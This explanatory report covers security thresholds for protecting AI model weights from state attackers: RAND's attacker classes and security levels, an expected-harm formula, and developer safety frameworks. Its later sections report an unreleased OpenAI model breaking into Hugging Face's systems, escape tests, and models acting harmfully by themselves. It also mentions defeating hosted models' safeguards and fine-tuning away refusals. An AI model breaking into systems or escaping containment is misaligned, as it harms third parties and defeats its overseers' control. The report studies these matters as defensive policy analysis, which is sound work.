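# Which AI capabilities should trigger protection against state attackers

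## What does it mean to protect a model against state attackers?

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that hold what the model learned during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Many developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, keep the weights on guarded servers and sell access to the model's answers. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

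A developer that keeps its model closed has to protect it from theft by anyone from hobbyists to the intelligence services of large states. Ordinary good security practice will keep out most hobbyists, but keeping out an intelligence service can mean redesigning data centres, vetting staff and slowing down research. It makes little sense to do this for every model, so the usual proposal is to require the strongest protection only when a model gains a particular capability, called a trigger. People disagree about which capabilities should be triggers.

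### What a thief gets

The case for guarding weights, rather than some other part of an AI system, is that training a model costs far more than running it, which makes theft attractive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), set out this argument and supplied the vocabulary that most later work uses. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, data and accumulated know-how. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. These prices are for an earlier generation of models. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. They also need the model's architecture, the layout of its network, but they may be able to work that out from the weights.

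A copied model also loses its safeguards. Some safeguards run alongside the model on the developer's servers, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring for suspicious patterns, and the power to suspend an account. These stay behind when someone steals the weights. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but a thief can change this behaviour by training the model further. Thiergart (2025) made this point in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, and added that the developer no longer controls who uses the model or for what.

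Unlike the theft of an object, the theft of weights cannot be reversed by recovering what was taken, because the thief can make more copies. The developer may not even notice the theft, since it still has the original. It can correct a flaw in its own hosted model or switch the model off, but it can do neither to a copy on someone else's machines. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both models became available to the public. A state might well prefer to keep stolen weights to itself, and the damage would then look quite different, but the developer would have no say in that choice.

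*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes stolen weights from stolen knowledge of how to design and train models. Stolen weights give the thief a working capability immediately, without further research, but they do not by themselves enable him to build the next model.

### Five classes of attacker

The term "state attacker" is too vague to design a defence around, because it covers groups as different as a small country's police hackers and a major power's best team. RAND therefore defined five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and described each by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions unchanged.

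| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No prior infrastructure or access | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professionals; skilled groups on low-priority targets |
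| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider also has access | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the resources of a state | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
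| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in more than one row. RAND estimated that the top cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. Whether a developer faces OC5 therefore depends partly on how much a capable state wants its model. From here on, "state attacker" means an attacker operating at OC4 or OC5.

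The budget grows only tenfold between criminals at OC3 and states at OC4, but an OC4 attacker also has a government's backing. That backing provides legal cover, the ability to intercept communications, and people trained in human intelligence and physical operations as well as hacking. RAND asked experts to estimate how likely a single operation would be to succeed with each of 38 attack methods against an average technology company. Eight of the methods were probably out of reach for everyone up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. For one of these, getting an agent hired by the target, the experts gave an OC3 operation at most a 20 percent chance of success, an OC4 operation 40 to 60 percent, and an OC5 operation more than 80 percent.

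These scores are rough averages of opinion. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. The scores for states may also be too low, since several of the national security experts said that the great majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

### From SL3 to SL5

RAND matched each class of attacker to a security level, SL1 to SL5, and listed the minimum measures a system would need at each level. The levels are cumulative. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by states. RAND describes SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. State-level protection here means SL4 or SL5.

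SL3 differs most clearly from the levels above it in where the weights are stored. At SL3, a developer keeps them in a few centrally managed places, on machines not shared with less secure software, and staff work with them through programs that make copying difficult. At SL4, the weights move to a physically separate setup, which can be one server or a whole data centre, and every link to the outside passes through specialised hardware too simple to run arbitrary code. At SL5, they are kept either on a network with no outside connection or inside tamper-proof devices that can run the model but cannot release the weights, though RAND knew of no existing device of this kind.

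*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a later draft of what SL5 might look like in practice. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government. Under the draft, the developer does its research on a network cut off from all others. The most sensitive models are held in "weight enclaves" within that network. Each enclave is in a single facility and runs only tested and cryptographically signed code. Large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues concede may rule out training one model across several distant sites.

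A second measure exploits the size of the weights. A frontier model takes up a terabyte or more, but its answers are short pieces of text, so a developer can cap the rate at which data leaves the system at a level that allows useful work but makes copying the weights very slow. At SL3, such caps cover only some of the ways staff access the weights. At SL4, hardware enforces a cap on all network connections combined, which RAND tentatively suggested setting at 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. A full copy would then take twenty years, but a thief may not need one, because compressed models work fairly well and part of a model may be enough. RAND advised developers to assume that the real target is at least ten times smaller than the full weights, which would reduce the time to at most two years.

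At SL5, the suggested limit on data leaving the isolated network is 50 gigabytes a month by any route, including discs and paper, and several people must approve each removal. That still allows 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of a one-terabyte model, so the protection must come more from the approvals than from the limit. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output caps in general. Some thought they were extremely useful and imposed almost no burden, while others thought they were ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work. RAND warned that output caps may stop working if much smaller models acquire dangerous capabilities.

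SL3 already requires background checks on all employees, and screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. RAND based its SL4 staff requirements on the US programme for judging the reliability of people who handle nuclear weapons, and added some monitoring of employees, help from counterintelligence agencies where possible, and vetting of investors. At SL5 nobody works with the system alone, and senior officials and people who handle sensitive material receive personal protection to make them harder to threaten or extort. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting for SL5, with the highest required for anyone who enters the most sensitive areas unescorted. They leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help.

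All of these measures are based on the assumption that a state will have some means of entry the defender doesn't know about, so any one defence may fail without warning. RAND therefore asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

It is uncertain how well the levels match the attackers. Some of RAND's experts believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. SL4 and SL5 are therefore best read as informed estimates of the security needed to stop these attackers, which nobody has tested against them.

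### Why protection follows capability

The security levels describe what protection against a given attacker would involve, but RAND stated explicitly that they do not imply which models need that protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise limit their framework to what an organisation would need if it wanted to secure a given asset against a given adversary.

Developers have tried to specify when stronger protections are needed in published safety frameworks, of which Anthropic's and OpenAI's, both from late 2023, were early examples. In such a framework, a company commits to particular precautions once its models reach a capability threshold, which is a specified ability such as giving substantial help with a certain kind of weapon. The draft SL5 standard, the most detailed account of SL5, also relies on capability thresholds but leaves each organisation to choose its own. It applies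 to "covered models", which Thiergart and colleagues define as frontier models past those thresholds.

The main reason not to protect every model against state attackers is the burden on the company, most of which is not financial. At RAND's SL4, the security team can veto product and network decisions, and the company sacrifices much more productivity and convenience than at lower levels. At SL5, it leaves a broken system down rather than make an exception to a security rule to repair it. These sacrifices would bring no benefit for a model that could do little harm in anyone's hands. They would also be pointless for an open-weight model, since anyone can download another copy.

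Tying protection to capability is difficult partly because someone has to measure the capability, and RAND described the assessment of large-scale risk from models as a nascent field. RAND allowed for the cautious option of protecting potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them. The assessment also has to consider the capability a thief could obtain, which may exceed what the developer's product displays. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that techniques applied after the main training can greatly raise a model's abilities at low cost, and a thief could apply them.

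Timing is probably the more difficult problem. A shielded building takes years to construct, so a developer can't wait until a model crosses the threshold to start one. The SL5 Task Force has therefore begun with the requirements that take longest to meet. It wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. For a trigger to work, developers need some warning before a model reaches it.

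There are four main candidates for the trigger:

- **Help with biological or chemical weapons.** The model gives people substantial uplift, meaning that they can do much more towards making such a weapon than they could without it.
- **Automation of AI research.** The model does so much of the work of AI researchers that its owner can build better models much faster; Thiergart and colleagues treat a company approaching this point as a primary use case for SL5.
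- **Autonomous cyber offence.** The model can find weaknesses in computer systems and break into them with little human direction.
- **General strategic value.** The model is so useful to a country's economy, defence and infrastructure that a rival state would want it whether or not it posed any one specific danger, a concern close to the one from which IFP, a US think tank, argues for a national sprint towards SL5.

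People who favour any of these triggers tend to have one of two goals. The first, misuse prevention, is to keep a dangerous capability away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. The second, lead denial, is to stop a rival state from gaining a military, economic or technical advantage by theft.

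## How does a capability determine which attackers to defend against?

To set the security level for a capability threshold, a developer has to work out who would use the capability to do harm and how they might obtain the weights. Two equally dangerous models can therefore need quite different levels of security.

### The thief and the user

The people who would do the most harm with a stolen model may not be able to steal it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, applies this reasoning to its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google expects a model at that threshold to give the most uplift to actors with low to medium resources, and it thinks these actors are unlikely to be as capable of theft as even an OC3 group. It therefore recommends SL2+, its name for RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders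 and well-resourced non-state groups, while accepting that a theft could be highly damaging.

A state can steal a model that teaches beginners to make weapons, but it may have little use for the model if it already has a weapons programme. The case for protection against state attackers is most direct when the state that steals the model would also use it to do harm.

Developers usually define capability thresholds by the users a model could help. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, collected the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons covered models that could help novices, while Anthropic's higher threshold covered models that could help moderately resourced state programmes. The security commitments in these policies concern attackers who might steal the model,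 and call for protection against more sophisticated attackers as capabilities become more concerning. This makes sense if more dangerous capabilities attract more sophisticated thieves, which may not be the case.

RAND's classes rank attackers by their ability to carry out a theft, so they can't settle which attackers a given capability should be defended against. A skilled biologist who knows nothing about hacking is at best an OC1 thief but could still be a very dangerous user. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, has a separate scheme that sorts potential biological attackers by their abilities in AI and biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which discusses both schemes, nobody has yet standardised how to analyse adversaries across weapons and cyber misuse.

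### The second-hand route

A weak user could get the weights from a state that stole them and then sold them, gave them away or lost them. There is no public record of this happening with a frontier model, so the nearest precedents come from the trade in hacking tools, which governments also buy and try to keep secret.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the spread of one such tool, a kit of 23 exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) for breaking into iPhones. In February 2025 the group's researchers captured parts of the kit that a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year criminals operating from China had put it on fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency. Google's researchers don't know how the kit spread, but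 they suspect an active second-hand market. According to SecurityWeek, the security company iVerify judged that a nation-state-grade kit had reached criminals who carry out mass attacks.

A state can also obtain tools from a weaker thief. *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (US Department of Justice, 2026) describes how Peter Williams stole eight exploit components from his employer over three years. The company sold such software only to the US government and selected allies. Williams sold the components for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency to a Russian broker that openly advertises reselling exploits to customers including the Russian government. A developer worried only about states therefore still has to prevent theft by its own insiders, whom RAND puts in OC3.

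Hacking tools are an imperfect guide to what would happen to stolen weights. An exploit has to reach the victim's device to work, which gives other people a chance to capture it. Google's researchers, for example, recovered the complete Coruna kit from scam websites. A state can run a stolen model on its own servers without exposing the weights to anyone. On the other hand, software updates can stop an exploit from working, and Coruna does not work against the latest version of the iPhone software. Nobody can patch a stolen model, so a leak years after the theft could still do harm.

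A state would also have reasons not to publish a stolen model. In an informal blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that states are unlikely to do so because revealing the theft would harm them diplomatically. The developer could recognise its own model, for example by having trained it to respond to a secret phrase. Banerjee thinks that other governments might pay more than $100 million for a copy, though less if open-weight models were only a few months behind. These arguments make deliberate publication look less likely than a quiet sale to another government. They are less reassuring about accidental leaks, because the risk of a leak depends on how well the thief secures its copy.

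### What theft adds and what protection costs

Even when the thief can use the model or pass it on, the theft may add little to the harm the same people could have done by other means, such as using an open-weight model or tricking a hosted one into ignoring its safeguards. Only this marginal harm counts. Google accordingly says it may lower its recommended security level for a model with no meaningful advantage over publicly available models that have weaker security. It adds that its recommendations will be of limited social use unless the whole field follows them, because one careless developer can make the others' precautions largely pointless.

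This reasoning holds for each developer separately but is dangerous for the field. If three companies have equally capable models, each can say that securing its own would achieve little while the other two remain exposed. Marginal harm can therefore be low either because protection is unnecessary or because nobody has coordinated it.

Protection also has to be worth the disruption to the developer's work. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* uses "security doomer" for people who think that AI systems can't be protected from sophisticated state attackers, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage calls this perspective reasonable, but argues that protection is sometimes worthwhile and that the weights are a good thing to protect. Even if better engineering made protection possible, it might still slow research too much.

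### Expected harm from theft

These considerations can be combined in a simple formula. For a model protected at security level *s*, add up over every attacker class *i*:

**H(s) = Σᵢ aᵢ × pᵢ(s) × mᵢ**

- **H(s)** is the expected harm from theft over some period, such as a year.
- **aᵢ** is the chance that attackers of class *i* try to steal the weights.
- **pᵢ(s)** is the chance that they succeed, if they try, against security level *s*.
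- **mᵢ** is the marginal harm if they succeed.

Moving from SL2 to SL4 is worthwhile if the reduction in expected harm, H(SL2) − H(SL4), is greater than the cost of the move. The marginal harm from a theft is the harm the thief does itself, plus the harm that recipients would do if the thief passed the weights on, multiplied by the chance that it does so.

This example compares two imaginary models. The "poison model" helps amateurs make a known poison, but an open-weight model already gives them most of that help. The "weapons-lab model" greatly speeds up a state's weapons research. All the numbers are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

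| Attacker class | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success at SL2 | Chance of success at SL4 | Marginal harm, poison model | Marginal harm, weapons-lab model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC2 | 80% | 5% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| OC3 | 50% | 40% | 2% | 10 | 10 |
| OC4 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0 | 1,000 |

The example leaves out OC1, which adds little, and OC5, which neither SL2 nor SL4 is meant to stop.

For the poison model at SL2, OC2 attackers contribute 0.8 × 0.05 × 100 = 4 units of expected harm and OC3 attackers contribute 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2. The state contributes nothing because it has no use for the model. The total is 6 units at SL2 and 0.1 at SL4, so moving from SL2 to SL4 prevents 5.9 units. For the weapons-lab model, the state contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 400 units at SL2 and 100 at SL4. Including the small contribution from OC3 attackers, the move prevents about 302 units. If the move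 costs the equivalent of 50 units, it is worthwhile only for the weapons-lab model.

The open-weight alternative only partly explains the poison model's low figure. Even if there were no alternative and an amateur with the stolen weights would add 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the move would save about 42 units, which is still less than it costs. SL3, which is meant to stop both OC2 and OC3, would provide most of that saving anyway.

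The result changes if states sell or leak what they steal. Suppose the state has a 20 percent chance of selling or leaking the poison model, which would then reach 50 amateurs who each add 100 units of harm. The state's marginal harm rises from 0 to 0.2 × 50 × 100 = 1,000, the same as for the weapons-lab model, and the move to SL4 now prevents about 306 units of harm. If the chance of a sale or leak is 1 percent, the move prevents only 21. If the move costs 50 units, it is worth making when the chance is above about 3 percent.

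The weapons-lab result can also change. If the state could soon build a comparable model itself, the theft might add only 100 units of harm. The move would then save about 32 units, which is too little to make it worthwhile.

### Which terms can be estimated

The chance of success is the easiest term to study, because part of it depends on engineering. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), for example, describes a scheme for moving from SL3 towards SL4 by making covert copying of the weights take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Engineers can calculate or test such times, but not the chance that a state recruits an employee. RAND found that its experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks but disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, where states are strongest. RAND's feasibility scores also don't provide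 the figures the formula needs for SL2 and SL4, because they assume a victim with roughly SL1 security.

Time also matters, because repeated attempts raise the chance that one of them works. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, defines each level of weight security as a 95 percent chance of defeating the matching attacker's attempt to steal the weights in under two months. If an attacker made a new, independent attempt every two months, a system that barely met this definition would have about a 26 percent chance of losing its weights within a year. Real attempts are not independent, since a failure can alert the defender or teach the attacker something.

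There is much less evidence on the chance of an attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there are no cases from which to calculate a rate. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, since thefts can go unnoticed. Dean polled security professionals anonymously at workshops and reported a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030. That forecast combines the chance of an attempt with the chance of success, and people who attend AI security workshops may be unusually worried about theft.

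Marginal harm is even harder to estimate. The closest published parallel to the formula is in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The paper models cyberattacks carried out with AI rather than the theft of weights, but the structure is nearly the same: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success, and the damage from each success. It first estimates the risk with little or no use of AI, then how much AI adds to it. Its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), also sets out the first step. This baseline has the same role as the thief's alternatives in the formula.

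Murray and colleagues built nine such models. For one of them, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates before and after a discussion. Their estimates of AI's effect on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage done, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. The estimates also varied more as the benchmark tasks representing AI ability got harder. Murray and colleagues also simulated experts with language models, and the simulated estimates of uplift were often lower than the human ones. In seven of the nine models, current AI increased the risk, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

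The same difficulty is likely to be worse for weight theft. Cybercrime analysts can start with past attacks and known losses, but the marginal harm of a stolen frontier model depends on what a secretive government or an unknown buyer would do with it. The chance that a state passes the weights on is also a guess. Coruna and the Williams case show that guarded tools spread, but we can't work out how often from them, because nobody can count the tools that stayed secret. In the invented example, the choice between SL2 and SL4 for the poison model depends on whether the chance of a state passing on the weights is nearer 1 percent or 20 percent, and no published evidence is good enough to show which.

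## What do developers and laws now say triggers state-level protection?

Google and Anthropic both recommend SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research, and Anthropic also recommends it for models that can help create novel chemical or biological weapons. Neither company recommends SL5 for any capability, and neither has unconditionally promised to reach SL4. OpenAI requires extra security at several capability thresholds, but its published framework does not tie that security to a class of attacker. The legal duties OpenAI describes are even less specific.

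### The levels side by side

The table compares version 3.1 of Google's framework (April 2026), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Anthropic column shows the company's recommendations for the whole industry, because its plans for itself are more modest.

| Trigger | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
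| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | SL2+ | Precautions against opportunistic theft | High threshold: OpenAI's own "High" security controls |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | No separate threshold | Roughly SL4 | Critical threshold: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate controls |
| Cyber offence | SL2+ | No threshold | High: "High" controls. Critical: halt, as above |
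| Large-scale manipulation | SL2+ | No threshold | No threshold |
| Acceleration of AI research | SL3 | Roughly SL4, if AI doubles the pace of progress | High: "High" controls |
| Full automation of AI research | SL4 | Roughly SL4 | Critical: halt, as above |
| General strategic value | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Standing of these entries | Recommendation to the field | Recommendation to the industry | OpenAI's own voluntary requirement |

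Google and Anthropic agree about full automation of AI research but disagree about the stages before it. Google's upper threshold is met when a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. Its lower threshold, for which it recommends SL3, is met when the use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

A model can reach Anthropic's single threshold in two ways. Either the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, so that one year brings as much as two did before, plausibly because of automation. If AI tools doubled the pace of progress while people still did part of the research, Google would recommend SL3 and Anthropic roughly SL4.

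OpenAI sets its Critical threshold for AI research higher than Anthropic's doubling. It requires either a superhuman research agent or a sustained fivefold speed-up, so that an advance like the one from o1 to o3 takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. A model meets the much lower High threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer would.

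For weapons, Anthropic recommends SL4 for models that can stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists able to design a new agent. A well-resourced team could use such a model to develop and deploy a weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading universities. OpenAI's Critical threshold is similar, but also covers a model that can make a known biological threat from start to finish without human help. Google recommends a security level for only one threshold in this area, which covers uplift to people with low to medium resources.

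The companies differ most over cyber offence. Google has a threshold for models that greatly assist high-impact attacks, and accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but recommends only SL2+. OpenAI rates a model High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important software flaws. It rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. Anthropic's recommendations don't include a cyber threshold. The remaining row in its table, on misaligned AI systems that could sabotage the organisations using them, doesn't specify a level of protection for the weights.

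None of the three companies has a threshold for general strategic value, although the wording of Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes close to one. In principle, it covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, including energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. OpenAI would have difficulty adding a threshold for strategic value under its existing rules, because it tracks a capability only if it could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A rival state's gain in economic or military strength may not count as severe harm.

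In these recommendations, Anthropic explicitly mentions state attackers only in the entry on automated research. There it asks developers to show that stolen weights would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even if the thieves are backed by "top-tier states", and suggests security roughly in line with SL4. A model that could automate AI research might well attract a top-priority state operation, which only SL5 is meant to stop, so SL4 may be too weak to meet Anthropic's goal.

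Anthropic leaves room to adjust the level, because it would set security requirements according to the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Parties to such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. SL4 is therefore an estimate of what developers would need if no agreement covered the strongest attackers.

### What SL2+ adds to SL2

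SL2+ has no counterpart in RAND's scale. Google gives these examples of the measures it adds to SL2 against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups:

- a team dedicated to risks from insiders, and background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments, or sandboxes, for processing any input that Google does not trust
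- test attacks that imitate well-resourced adversaries
- a continuous search for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

With these measures, SL2+ addresses similar attackers to SL3, which RAND designed to stop criminal groups and insiders. But the measures are less strict than those for SL3. RAND would require background checks on all employees, whereas Google mentions them only for people with sensitive access. Google's examples also leave out the central storage of weights that RAND requires.

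In its tests, Google would imitate adversaries including "advanced persistent threat" groups, which is security researchers' term for skilled, patient intruders, many of whom work for governments. Testing defences against such groups is useful, but it does not mean that SL2+ protects against states.

Google also uses RAND's security levels loosely. It adopts the goals and principles of each level but not RAND's lists of measures, and it expects the measures to change a great deal. For SL4, it mentions isolating the weights, improving data-centre security and reducing the number of ways into the system. A company could do all of this without the hardware limits on outgoing data that RAND describes, so two companies that both claim SL4 could have quite different defences.

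### How the triggers moved

In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google raised the security levels for weapons, cyber offence and manipulation to SL2+, with the stated aim of protecting against non-state actors and insiders. It listed no change to the levels for AI research. Google also introduced lower "tracked" thresholds for capabilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. One covers weapons and another covers a model's ability to evade oversight, but neither has a recommended security level.

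Anthropic's triggers have changed more. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate and adapt autonomously. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that this level of autonomy did not justify those safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.

Anthropic extended its weapons thresholds to states in March 2025 by adding one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its AI research threshold in two, one for models that could fully automate entry-level research and one for models that could dramatically speed up progress. Anthropic made these changes to clarify which capabilities would need safeguards beyond ASL-3, the set it was then preparing.

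Among the security measures that Anthropic had planned for ASL-3, as described on a web page where Anthropic (2026) records updates to the policy, were:

- temporary access to the weights, granted only with a colleague's approval
- a ban on unapproved software on staff computers
- fake model weights to catch intruders
- searches of its offices for listening devices

These plans were not binding. In May 2025 Anthropic reduced the set of attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. It had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and now excluded all state-compromised insiders and other sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that its ASL-3 threat models did not warrant protection against either group. For weapons, it thought that a general method of defeating the hosted model's safeguards was more likely than theft to give large numbers of people unguarded access.

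Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. By version 3.4, the weapons threshold for which it recommends SL4 referred to a "well-resourced team" instead of state programmes. Such a team could be a state laboratory or a wealthy terrorist group. The user described in the 2025 threshold might also have been able to steal the model, but the new wording gives little indication of who the thief would be.

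Anthropic has also had trouble defining the threshold for AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of the two 2025 thresholds, but it found this increasingly hard to establish with confidence and relied on subjective judgement more than it would have liked. In April, Anthropic clarified that the new threshold requires AI progress as a whole to double, rather than the productivity of researchers.

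In July, Anthropic addressed a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research while other sources of progress, such as growth in computing power, slow down. Progress might then be much faster than it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. A thief might still gain a very useful research tool, so a model could fall below the SL4 trigger under this definition even though a state had good reason to steal it.

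### OpenAI's High and Critical standards

The test version of OpenAI's framework, published in late 2023, promised tailored security to prevent the theft of any model with High or Critical risk. The 2025 version requires OpenAI, at the High level, to analyse the threats to its systems, divide its networks, restrict staff to the access their jobs require, vet its suppliers, monitor for intrusions around the clock and bring in outside auditors. Several people must approve changes to critical infrastructure.

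The same controls apply to all three High thresholds. A model that helps novices make known biological weapons therefore needs the same basic security as one that greatly assists every OpenAI researcher. OpenAI says its practices are designed to protect against "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from a lone hacker to an intelligence agency. It refers to general security standards, such as ISO 27001, rather than RAND's levels. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, asked OpenAI to specify which attackers it does and does not plan to withstand, and to plan for making SL5 available as an option.

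Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI commits to halting further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The framework does not set a security standard for that level. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. It later concluded that Astra met the threshold.

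According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some training and evaluation of Astra continued under new, stricter security rules, while a significant number of other tasks stayed paused until they could meet those rules. The rules require stronger isolation for code written by models and tighter separation of risky work from the internet. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of accounts with permanent high-level access.

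These rules do not specify a class of attacker either, and they are largely meant to contain the models themselves. OpenAI introduced them after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For Astra, OpenAI identified two routes to severe cyber harm that its safeguards had to cover: malicious people using the model, and the model acting harmfully by itself. The first could in principle include someone who had stolen the weights, but OpenAI did not list theft as a separate route.

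Some of the same measures can help contain a model and protect it from theft. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training clusters with no internet connection and tests in which the company's strongest models try to escape. RAND calls for isolated networks at SL5, and cutting a cluster off from the internet probably does make theft harder. But escape tests do not show whether a state could get in, for instance by recruiting an employee or tampering with hardware.

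Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting the framework. The 2025 version still appears to be the latest published, and its levels remain in use. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that the company released a model rated Critical for cybersecurity to a small group of vetted customers.

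### Commitments, plans and recommendations

Google presents its levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply. It can continue developing or releasing its own models once security reaches the recommended level, or if it judges the existing security adequate on other grounds. One such ground is that its security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. If every leading company stayed at SL2, Google could meet this test without reaching SL4. For full automation, Google says the whole field must adopt SL4.

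Anthropic distinguishes its plans from its recommendations. For known chemical and biological weapons, it plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet its own recommendation. For novel weapons, it recommends roughly RAND's SL4 but plans only protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. ASL-3's scope, last revised in 2025, excludes insiders compromised by a state, whereas SL4 is meant to address state attackers who can place or recruit insiders.

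Anthropic's plan for automated research is mainly to work towards better security. The company will fund ambitious research projects, already launched by April 2026, on protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees. The plan includes no date for reaching SL4. Anthropic keeps its recommendations separate from the plan because it does not want to commit to them unilaterally.

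Anthropic makes firmer commitments in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make a convincing argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies in the more likely case of a close race in which some competitors have weak security.

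OpenAI's controls are requirements it sets for itself, so they are firmer than a recommendation to others. It may still relax them if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it would have to establish that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

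Google and OpenAI apply their security measures during development as well as at release. This matters because a state could steal a model before the public knows it exists. Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones, which give it some warning that a model may soon need more security.
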